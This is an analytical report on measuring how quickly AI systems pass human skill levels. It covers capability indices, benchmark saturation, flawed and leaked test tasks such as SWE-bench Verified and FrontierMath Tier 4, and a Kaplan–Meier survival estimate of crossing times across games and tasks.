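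| Older question-answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Untested | None made |

(WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and chemistry. The Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro consist of long practical tasks.)

The date AI passes a group of people depends heavily on the ability measured. On the single scale, AI passed domain experts in May 2025. But every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on scientific knowledge, while domain experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence in August 2026. The crossing dates for experts on these two abilities therefore differ by three years or more, which is longer than the 29 months AI took to climb from average human to expert on the single scale.

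The early date for science depends a good deal on the tests used. Specialists with doctorates scored 43% on WMDP's chemistry questions, while the best model scored 81%. The researchers thought the benchmarks rewarded breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. A broad quiz favours a language model that has read about every part of chemistry over a chemist who knows one part well.

The four-ability scale is unstable in its own way, because people and models have taken so few of the same tests that many combinations of abilities and weights explain the scores equally well. Repeated runs gave consistent definitions of the abilities only after the researchers assumed that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last.

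Even then, only six of the ten runs agreed on where the human groups stand, and the dates in the table come from those six. The other four put the human groups lower on agentic capabilities and higher on fluid intelligence. In those runs, AI would soon pass every group on agentic tasks but had not yet reached the average human at fluid reasoning, and so had not entered the human range there. Both sets of positions fit the scores equally well, so the six-to-four majority is no reason to believe its dates. Using one set instead of the other shifts the dates by anywhere from a few months to years.

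### What have newer models done to the 2027 projection?

When the lab made its projection, the strongest model in its data was GPT-5, at 2.81. Stronger models have appeared since, but Epoch AI reports their scores in ECI points, so checking the projection requires converting between the two scales.

On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 is 0.84 units above the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is worth about 24 ECI points. The lab's units look smaller, since it had removed eight benchmarks and changed the anchor. GPT-5 is 0.98 units above Claude 3 Opus on the original scale and nearly 1.27 on the lab's, which suggests that one of the lab's units is worth about 18 points. The top performer is 1.72 of the lab's units above GPT-5, which corresponds to an ECI of roughly 182 at about 18 points a unit, or 191 at about 24.

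Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an ECI of 166. That is 16 points higher than GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, or a gain of about 15 points a year. At that pace the best models would reach 182 in October 2027 and 191 in May 2028. The lab's projection has held up so far, or is at most about seven months too early. This check does not show that 4.53 is the right place for the top performer.

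The pace itself may change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024 and updated since, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the index's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving faster. Anthropic's models made a similar jump only in late 2025 and are now improving faster than OpenAI's. If so, a line drawn through several years of leading models mixes slow and fast periods, and its projected dates could be too late. The data behind these separate trends are sparse, and some of the speed-up may come from the choice of benchmarks.

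The newest models' scores also depend on which ability is measured. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for particular fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, it calculates them by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimating only the models' capabilities. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the recent pace.

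Two more models came out in November 2026. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 69.9% on a test of long coding tasks, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. To keep up the pace since GPT-5, a model would need an ECI of about 169 by that month.

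These two models lead the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested them and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though AI had passed the domain expert 18 months earlier on the lab's single scale.

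## Does the choice of benchmark make recent crossings look faster?

AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, while the best scores on some recent benchmarks have gone from near zero to near perfect in little over a year. Part of that contrast may come from how the tests are designed. Benchmark designers decide how much the questions vary in difficulty, when to publish them, which people to compare with AI and how to mark the answers. Each decision can make a crossing look faster or slower, even if AI improves at a steady rate.

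### Similar questions, fast climb

Suppose AI's ability $\theta$ rises by exactly one unit a year, and the chance that a system solves a question of difficulty $d$ is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

This is the score equation of Ho and colleagues with a slope of 1, applied to one question instead of a whole benchmark. If every question has difficulty 0, the expected score $s$ equals $p$, and turning the equation round gives the ability needed for any score:

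$$\theta = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 20% needs an ability of −1.39 and a score of 80% needs +1.39, so the climb takes 2.8 years.

Now let the difficulties run evenly from −5 to 5. The expected score is the average over all the questions:

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1}{10}\int_{-5}^{5}\sigma(\theta - d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{1}{10}\ln\frac{1+e^{\theta+5}}{1+e^{\theta-5}}$$

Solving for ability gives

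$$\theta = \ln\frac{e^{10s}-1}{e^{5}-e^{10s-5}}$$

For 80% this is ln(2980/128.3), or 3.15, and by symmetry 20% needs −3.15. The climb from 20% to 80% now takes 6.3 years, more than twice as long, although AI improves at the same speed on both tests. Ho and colleagues describe a benchmark's slope as controlling how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Fitting their equation to this wider test would give a slope of about 0.44 instead of 1.

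The spread matters less if people have taken the same test. The table shows the expected scores of test-takers at four levels of ability.

| Ability | All questions equally hard | Difficulties from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 7% |
| −1 | 27% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 60% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93% |

If beginners have an ability of −1 and experts 1, AI takes two years to get from one to the other on either test. If beginners are at −5 and experts at 5, the crossing takes ten years, but the narrow test can't time it because most beginners would score zero on its 50 equally hard questions and most experts would score 100%. Narrow tests can therefore time only short crossings. The spread of question difficulty also distorts any chart that starts from a benchmark's first AI score instead of a beginner's score, as the chart that TIME reprinted does.

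Some real benchmarks are narrow. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated the difficulty of individual questions and found a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 0.29 on HellaSwag (predicting how a passage continues), and 0.55 on a more varied test. The evenly spread test above has a standard deviation of 2.9. The comparison is rough because units of difficulty depend on how each study fits its scale, but a spread of 0.55 in these units would lengthen the climb only from 2.8 to 2.9 years.

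A test that covers a wide range of difficulty also has a narrower useful range over time, because systems master the easy questions first and those questions then stop distinguishing between systems, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains. Adding harder questions can restore the range. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) compared scores on the first third of each of nine subtests with scores on the first two-thirds and the whole. Scores bunched near the top on the short versions and spread out as harder questions were added.

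The same effect can make AI's gains seem to move towards harder tasks. If ability rises from 0 to 2, the chance of solving an easy question (difficulty −3) goes from 95% to 99%, while the chance of solving a hard one (difficulty 3) goes from 5% to 27%. Nearly all the visible progress is on the hard question, though the only change is a steady rise in ability. *CurveShift* (2026) found that a model with a single rising ability reproduced most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks.

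### New tests start where current systems fail

Designers want a benchmark to last, so they aim it at tasks the best systems can't yet do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises a starting score of 0.1% to 10% for leading models and calls a benchmark dead if the best model scores 80% at release. Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, suggests questions so hard that a model three times better than today's would still score zero.

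That advice is sensible for comparing new models, but it leaves out the early part of a crossing. In the earlier example of a ten-year crossing, beginners are at −5, experts are at 5 and AI gains one unit a year. Suppose designers publish three benchmarks at different times during that crossing. Within each benchmark, all the questions are equally hard, and the best system scores 5% at launch.

| Launch, in years after AI reached beginner level | Experts' score on the test | Years from launch until AI passes experts |
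|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 8 |
| 5 | 89% | 5 |
| 8 | 28% | 2 |

All three benchmarks track the same crossing, and AI improves at a constant speed throughout. Measuring each curve from its benchmark's launch would still make the time to reach experts appear to fall from eight years to two. Beginners score below 1% on all three tests, so the scores can't be used to detect the years of the crossing that came before a launch.

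Developers also tend to drop a benchmark before the curve ends. If all the questions are equally hard, going from 80% to 99% takes 3.2 years, longer than going from 20% to 80%. A chart that stops at 80% leaves out this slow stretch and may end before AI has passed the best people.

### How long do benchmarks last?

Researchers use different criteria for when a benchmark is saturated. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80%. By that rule, 27 of its 52 benchmarks were saturated, including nearly all those released before 2025.

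Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, instead asked whether a benchmark still separates the best models. With $s_1$ and $s_5$ as the best and fifth-best scores and $n$ as the number of questions, their index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\frac{(s_1 - s_5)^2}{\text{SE}^2}\right), \qquad \text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap between the models is small compared with the noise. By this measure, 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. The index uses the square root of the number of questions, a choice made to keep very large tests from dominating, so a test of 500 questions counts as if it had 22. If the best model scores 81% and the fifth 77% on such a test, the index is 0.90, but it would be 0.09 if every question counted in full. When questions were counted in full, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same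 one of five saturation categories, though their order hardly changed.

Akhtar and colleagues also found more saturation among older benchmarks. A steady rate of progress would produce that pattern too, so it doesn't show that newer benchmarks saturate faster. To test that, we need start and end dates, and mathematics has the best series.

Marro, Yu and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) that each generation of mathematics tests saturates faster than the one before. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, came out in 2021. They credit Gemini 1.5 Pro with the first score above 90%, roughly three years later, but Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI's top model had already solved the problems easily in 2023. MATH, a set of competition problems also from 2021, was not saturated until OpenAI's o1 scored almost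 perfectly in December 2024. Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 problems of AIME, a hard American school competition, as soon as they appeared.

FrontierMath shows the change most clearly. Epoch AI released it in November 2024, with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers, because tests like GSM8K no longer separated the best models. Leading models solved under 2% of the problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest tier might remain beyond AI for several more years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers had each built from weeks of their own research, and warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

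| Date | Best reported system | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| Around the start of 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

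The July 2025 figure comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*; 量子位 gives it as about 5%. GPT-5 Pro's score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro's is from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro are from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June score is from its *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The last score is from 量子位. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after 14 months.

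The scores on the curve were not all measured the same way. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, in November 2025 Epoch AI increased the amount of text a model could process per problem tenfold, and reran only a selection of recent strong models. In June 2026 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62% on the original set, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would mean it solved about 61% of the sound problems. That is the extreme case, but it shows that the correction could explain a good part of the jump from 38% to 88%.

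The correction matters much less over the whole 14 months. Assuming equally hard questions, as above, the rise from 6.3% to 97.6% is a gain of 6.4 units of ability, or about 5.5 a year. On the extreme assumption, the tier would have started at about 10%, and the rate would still be about 5 a year. GSM8K scores rose from 55% to 90%, a gain of 2 units, in two to three years. Progress on Tier 4 was therefore roughly five to eight times as fast.

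A difference in spread can't easily explain so large a gap. If GSM8K's problems had been as varied as those of the wide test above, its climb would represent about 4 units instead of 2, only a twofold difference. School arithmetic problems are unlikely to be more varied than that. But nobody has shown that a unit of ability in school arithmetic equals a unit in research mathematics, so the comparison supports a real speed-up but doesn't establish its size.

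### Whose score marks the finish?

GSM8K also shows how much an exit date can depend on which people the AI is compared with. In 2021, children aged nine to 12 scored 60% on its problems and OpenAI's system scored 55%, according to Mint. OpenAI's researchers also wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. If the system gained one unit of ability a year, it would pass the children in about 11 weeks but would need 3.7 years to pass the bright middle-school students, even if those students missed one problem in 50.

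Human scores for language benchmarks have come from crowd workers, students and specialists. Akhtar and colleagues left these scores out of their definition of saturation because they are often missing or inconsistently measured. The choice of comparison group can make crossings look faster or slower. If benchmark designers have moved towards specialists as models improved, recent crossings would look slower than they would against the earlier groups.

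Nobody appears to have tested a group of mathematicians on Tier 4, so its 14 months are the benchmark's lifetime and can't count as a crossing time. Its successor, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. Every person would have scored zero when the benchmark appeared, so an AI passes the best human with its first solution.

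Some benchmark designers choose tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. These tests reverse the usual order, in which AI passes ordinary people before experts. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-ability scale, AI has been ahead of specialists on scientific questions since 2023, but ahead of average people on abstract puzzles only since around August 2026. Combining the average person's level on the puzzles with the specialist's level on the science questions would give a crossing time of about minus three years.

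Choosing puzzles that machines fail also hides earlier progress, because it leaves out the ones they could already solve. And when people score close to 100%, the date AI catches up depends on small details of the test. According to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored either 99.9% or 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depending on the software around it. The higher score suggests that AI has caught up with people, while the lower puts it well behind.

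### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the earlier SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. A model gets the code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress came from the models or the tasks.

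In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- 49 tasks had tests that insisted on details of one particular solution. In one, the tests look for a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
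- 26 tasks had tests for extra features that the description left out.
- Seven had other faults.

These faults lower scores. If the 82 tasks were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have solved nearly 97% of the sound tasks. Compared with a test of otherwise equal difficulty but no such ceiling, the rise from 20% to 80% would take 4.3 years instead of 2.8, so an exit date based on 80% would come too late.

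OpenAI also found an error in the opposite direction. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole gain of those six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions word for word.

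Leaked answers make a crossing look shorter if later models have seen more of them than earlier models, which is likely when the answers stay online. The two errors therefore partly cancel on SWE-bench Verified, and nobody knows the net effect. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed easy tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions.

OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, by guessing unstated details, by knowing the answers, or because the tests were too lenient. For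 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common label was that the tests checked too little. Lenient tests raise scores, unlike most of the faults found in the first audit.

There is less evidence of leaks from FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. The difference is not statistically significant, and leaked solutions would have raised the score on the problems OpenAI had. On one problem, the model apparently used a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, to skip much of the intended work.

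noze reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. The rebuilt test may also be harder for other reasons, so memory of the old flaws may not explain the whole drop.

### Do the combined measures avoid these problems?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up on four measures that combine many tests or cover a wide range of tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The research organisation METR defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, with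 models trained to reason step by step improving two to three times as fast as the others.

The timing of model releases doesn't seem to explain this result. More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated the analysis assuming the best score rose evenly between releases, and its main conclusions held. But the three measures draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

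A critique posted on a forum in 2026 argues that the agreement between the index and the time horizon may come from a flaw they share. Its reasoning runs as follows:

1. A benchmark score gives the order of models but not the size of the gaps between them. The index gets the gaps by assuming the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark, so that going from 27% to 50% always counts as one unit and from 50% to 88% as two. Another curve could fit the scores as well and give different gaps.
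2. Benchmark designers respond to models. From 2024 they published many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that the new reasoning models were good at. These tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, or about twice as sharply without a penalty that the fitting uses to limit extreme values.
3. The time horizon has a similar join. METR combined short, simple software actions with longer tasks, and progress seems to speed up where models move from one group to the other, at a score of about 25%.
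4. The join can produce odd results. Changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it had failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper.

By this argument, steady progress would seem to speed up in 2024 on both measures because both began giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope, had no such switch in tests and shows no change of pace.

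The critique's author called the evidence far from conclusive. The sharper tests might be enough to explain the index's near-doubling in pace, but only if the whole change in sharpness passed into the scale. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's slope to prevent that, and the critique doesn't measure how much of the change passes through. The WeirdML results don't settle the matter either, because Epoch AI has another explanation for them: models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models.

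*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) supports part of the criticism. It notes that the index treats each benchmark as a single question and that the choice of scale for a hidden quantity like ability is arbitrary. That choice affects claims about speed more than it affects the date when one model or group of people overtakes another, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' ranks in the critique's own calculation.

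### What would separate speed from artefact?

Chess avoids several of these problems because opponents of every strength are available, and anyone can run an old program against a new one. There are four ways researchers could make testing on other tasks more like testing in chess.

- **Run old systems on new tests.** If a benchmark appears in 2026 with the best system at 5%, the 2022 and 2024 systems should take it too. Many would score zero, as Ho and colleagues expect the first GPT and GPT-2 would on FrontierMath, so the test also needs easy questions.
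- **Set difficulty without using AI results.** Most studies estimate a question's difficulty from how often models fail it, which *CurveShift* calls circular when the aim is to measure how ability relates to difficulty. *Artificiality's First Exam* instead proposes generating sequence problems by rule, with a mathematical measure of complexity fixed in advance.
- **Give every system the same questions, tools and budget.** Adamczewski and Bloom did this with five systems and $300 for each problem. On METR's tasks and SWE-bench, newer models usually came with newer supporting software, so *CurveShift* concludes that nobody can isolate the model's own gain on hard tasks.
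- **Test at least two groups of people on the same questions.** Their scores would replace the launch date and the 80% mark as the ends of the measurement.

*CurveShift* also describes a way to tell a general rise in ability from a special gain on hard tasks. The method estimates each system's ability from the easy and medium questions alone and holds that estimate fixed. It sets the steepness of the hard questions in advance instead of fitting it, then tests whether newer systems do better on those questions than their estimated ability predicts.

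If old and new systems took the same wide test under the same conditions, a steady rate of progress would be strong evidence against a real acceleration, at least in the skills tested. If progress sped up, that would be hard to attribute to benchmark design. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the lack of benchmarks that span enough model releases, and this gap gets harder to fill as developers withdraw old models.

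## Which cases are missing, and how do they change the typical duration?

Better tests would make crossing times more accurate for the tasks researchers already measure. But the typical crossing time also depends on which tasks they include, and most lists consist mainly of tasks where AI has already beaten the best people.

A task usually gets into a compilation after people have built a series of programs for it and measured how well humans do it, and a machine has won. The AI Impacts invitation that led to *AI Performance on Human Tasks* was limited to skills "where machines have surpassed humans". This is *selection on success*. It is like estimating how long a doctorate takes by asking only people who have one, which leaves out students still writing after nine years and students who gave up.

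### What the lists leave out

The most obvious omissions are tasks where AI hasn't finished crossing the human skill range, such as the whole game of bridge. A compilation of finished crossings made in 1994 would have left out chess and Go, two of the slowest on record. In *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, Allis (1994) put the best Go programs at 8 to 10 kyu and wrote that a new player could learn enough to beat them in a few hundred games.

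AI crossed the human skill range in other tasks almost unnoticed. Qubic is noughts and crosses on a 4×4×4 cube, where four in a row wins, and Patashnik proved in 1980 that the first player can always win. *Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991) still predicted that programmers would solve Qubic by 2000. Allis later admitted that he and his coauthors hadn't known about the existing solution. He also thought that his own team's program already outplayed everyone at awari, an African game of sowing seeds around a board, but he couldn't prove it because the game had no official human champions. Even for Scrabble, the people he consulted disagreed about whether programs had passed the best players.

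Programmers also give up on tasks. *The Computer Olympiads 1989–2021* lists every game contested at the Computer Olympiad. Dominoes appears only in 1989 and gin rummy only in 1992. The announcement for the 1991 event, Allis (1991), *3rd Computer Games Olympiad*, offered 18 competitions, but four of them, cribbage, dominoes, gin rummy and 8×8 draughts, did not take place. The absence of an event doesn't prove that work on a game had stopped, since Chinook was already beating masters at 8×8 draughts. No compilation gives a crossing time for the other three games.

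Leaving out unfinished crossings makes the typical crossing look too short, because some of them have already lasted for decades. Leaving out abandoned efforts probably has the same effect, since people tend to give up where progress is slow. Leaving out unnoticed crossings probably makes the typical crossing look too long, because a quick crossing may be over before anyone starts keeping records, while a slow one leaves decades of tournaments and papers.

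### Censored durations and truncated lists

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, call these patients' survival times censored. A censored time is shorter than the true one, but it still shows that the patient lived at least that long.

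The start or end date of a crossing can be missing. The bridge crossing has not ended and has lasted at least 29 years. For Go, Grace could give only a latest possible start date, so that crossing lasted at least 30 years. Treating 30 years as Go's exact duration, or leaving Go out because its exact duration is unknown, makes the estimate of the typical duration too low.

Truncation loses more information because the case never gets onto the list. Under *right truncation*, a case is included only if it finished before the compiler's closing date. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* illustrates this with people who developed COVID-19 and died by 5 April 2020. Among people whose symptoms began on 31 March, the sample can include only those who died in less than five days, so the disease seems to kill faster than it does.

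The same thing happens with crossing times. AI entered the human range on ImageNet in 2012, and AI Impacts published its page on the task in October 2020. The page could report a finished crossing only because it took eight years or less. A crossing that began in 2012 on another task and took 20 years would not have qualified. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* explains, for a growing epidemic, that this bias is worse when many of the cases are recent. The bias therefore matters most for claims that crossings have become shorter.

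*Left truncation* is the loss of cases that finished before anyone began watching. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* notes that researchers sometimes overlook it. If someone started recording crossings in 1989, they would miss one that ran from 1975 to 1980 but include one that ran from 1975 to 1995. The recorded crossings would therefore be longer, on average, than crossings in general.

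### A survival estimate from five crossings

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates a typical duration without throwing censored cases away. It takes the cases in order of length and, each time one finishes, updates the estimated share of crossings that last longer. Suppose $n_j$ cases are still running just before duration $t_j$, and $d_j$ of them finish at $t_j$. The share of crossings that last longer than $t_j$ is

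$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1})\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right), \qquad S(0) = 1$$

A censored case counts as unfinished for as long as we know it was, then drops out of the calculation without counting as finished. The median is the first duration at which $S$ falls to one half or less.

This calculation uses five durations from AI Impacts: 3 years for ImageNet, 20 for StarCraft, over 30 for Go, 38 for draughts and 49 for chess. (AI Impacts gives about 21 years for StarCraft, but its dates, 1998 and 2018, are 20 years apart.) I leave out diabetic retinopathy because the first known program for it was already close to specialist level.

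| Years | What happens | Still running just before | Share lasting longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ImageNet finishes | 5 | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 20 | StarCraft finishes | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 30 | Go drops out, censored | 3 | 0.60 |
| 38 | Draughts finishes | 2 | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 49 | Chess finishes | 1 | 0 |

The share first falls below one half at 38 years, so the median is 38. If we had counted Go as finishing at exactly 30 years, the share would have dropped to 0.40 there and the median would have been 30.

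The eight-year difference comes from how the method handles Go. When Go drops out, its fifth of the weight is split equally between the two longer cases, draughts and chess, because the method allows for Go having lasted as long as either. The method doesn't use the fact that the Go crossing took at most 49 years. If Go took less than 38 years, its duration is the median of the five cases, and if it took longer, the median is 38. The median is between 30 and 38 years, and the Kaplan–Meier figure is at the top of that range.

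To illustrate what unfinished crossings can do, suppose we add two invented tasks that AI has not finished crossing, one watched for 40 years and the other for 60. The calculation now starts with seven cases:

1. At 3 years ImageNet finishes, and the share falls to 6/7, or 0.86.
2. At 20 years StarCraft finishes, and it falls to 5/7, or 0.71.
3. At 30 years Go drops out.
4. At 38 years four cases are still running. Draughts finishes, and the share falls to 0.71 × 3/4, or 0.54.
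5. At 40 years the first invented task drops out.
6. At 49 years two cases are still running. Chess finishes, and the share falls to 0.27.

The median is now 49 years, but I made up both of the new tasks, so this result is not evidence about real ones. It is also fragile. If I had set the observation period for the first invented task at 37 years instead of 40, the share would have fallen to 0.48 at 38 years, and the median would have gone back to 38.

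The next table compares several versions of the calculation. Each of the last three rows adds cases to the second row.

| Cases | Share lasting over 20 years | Share lasting over 38 years | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cases, Go counted as 30 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 30 |
| Five cases, Go censored at 30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 38 |
| Plus bridge, unfinished after 29 years | 0.67 | 0.33 | 38 |
| Plus two invented unfinished tasks (40 and 60 years) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 49 |
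| Plus two invented crossings of 5 years each | 0.43 | 0.21 | 20 |

Adding bridge, a real case that is still unfinished, leaves the median at 38 years. The last row represents quick crossings that nobody recorded, and adding them lowers the median to 20 years. Two missing cases of the same kind, either unfinished or quick, are enough to move the median as low as 20 years or as high as 49.

### How far can we trust the estimate?

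Five cases are very few for a survival curve. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* advises researchers to stop drawing the curve once fewer than five patients remain under observation. By that rule, the curve for crossing times should stop at 3 years. The standard errors are also large, about 22 percentage points for the estimate that 60% of crossings last more than 30 years.

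Even that error is probably too small, because the method assumes that cases finish independently. Draughts and chess programs both improved through deeper alpha-beta search on faster computers. The crossings for ImageNet, Go and StarCraft all ended between 2015 and 2018, after researchers had learned to train large neural networks. The five cases may therefore provide little more information than two independent ones would.

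How long a crossing takes also depends on how much effort people put into it. In 1994, programs had not yet crossed the human range in either Chinese chess or Go. Allis thought that Chinese chess programs lagged behind chess programs mainly because researchers had worked on them less. He did not accept that explanation for Go, since two of the leading programs had authors who were strong amateur players (5 dan) and the best programs could win large sums of money. Go programs were held back by the difficulty of the game.

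Abandoned tasks can bias the survival estimate as well as complicate its interpretation. Clark and colleagues explain that the method is valid only if censored cases are as likely to finish later as the cases that remain under observation. That assumption is reasonable for a task that is unfinished only because we are looking at it in 2026, but poor for one that researchers dropped because they expected to fail. If many of the censored cases were dropped for that reason, the estimated median will be too short.

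The exit date for StarCraft is also doubtful, because Korzekwa measured only up to a "high professional" level. Treating StarCraft as unfinished after 20 years leaves the median at 38 years but lowers the estimated share of crossings that finish within 20 years from 40% to 20%.

### A list fixed in advance

A compiler could avoid selection on success by starting from a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, before the results were known, and following every task on it. The early Computer Olympiads could supply such a list for games. Organisers offered or programmers contested 18 games at the first three events, from 1989 to 1991, counting Go once. The compiler would look for entry and exit dates for all 18, using the same two human levels for each. The compiler would record unfinished crossings as censored durations and keep games with no usable records on the list, marked as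 missing.

The set of games should stay fixed once chosen, but forecasters changed theirs. *Two-Player Perfect Information Games* (Hsu, 2015) reproduces the forecasts that researchers made in 1990 and 2000. The 2000 forecasts left out connect-four, Qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku and renju, all of which programmers had solved by then according to Hsu, and added shogi, Hex, Amazons and Lines of Action. Anyone timing only the games on the newer list would have replaced finished crossings with unfinished ones.

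For tasks other than games, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2017 notebook could serve as the fixed list, and someone compiling cases could follow its 72 unsolved metrics forward from that year. Video games dominate the solved metrics, so it would be better to sample from the notebook's problems rather than its metrics, though the compiler would first need a way to measure the many problems that have no metric.

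No compilation of crossing times appears to have used a rule like this. Allis came closest in 1994 with what he called the Olympic List, which consists of the 18 games above without dominoes, cribbage and gin rummy. He reported the state of the best programs for all 15, including games in which they were still weak, and he rated them as follows:

- Programmers had solved Qubic, connect-four, go-moku and nine men's morris.
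- Programs were stronger than the best people at awari and Othello.
- They had reached grandmaster strength or better at 8×8 draughts, 10×10 draughts and chess.
- They were below grandmaster strength at Chinese chess, renju and Go.
- Backgammon programs were close to the world's best, bridge programs were at amateur level at best, and the level of Scrabble programs was disputed.

Allis didn't date when programs first reached beginner level, so his survey doesn't provide crossing times, but his list of 15 games can be used to check AI Impacts' selection. Six of the games have completed crossings with at least rough start and end dates. AI Impacts timed only Go, chess and 8×8 draughts, which took at least 29 years each, and left out Othello, Scrabble and backgammon, which took at most 24.

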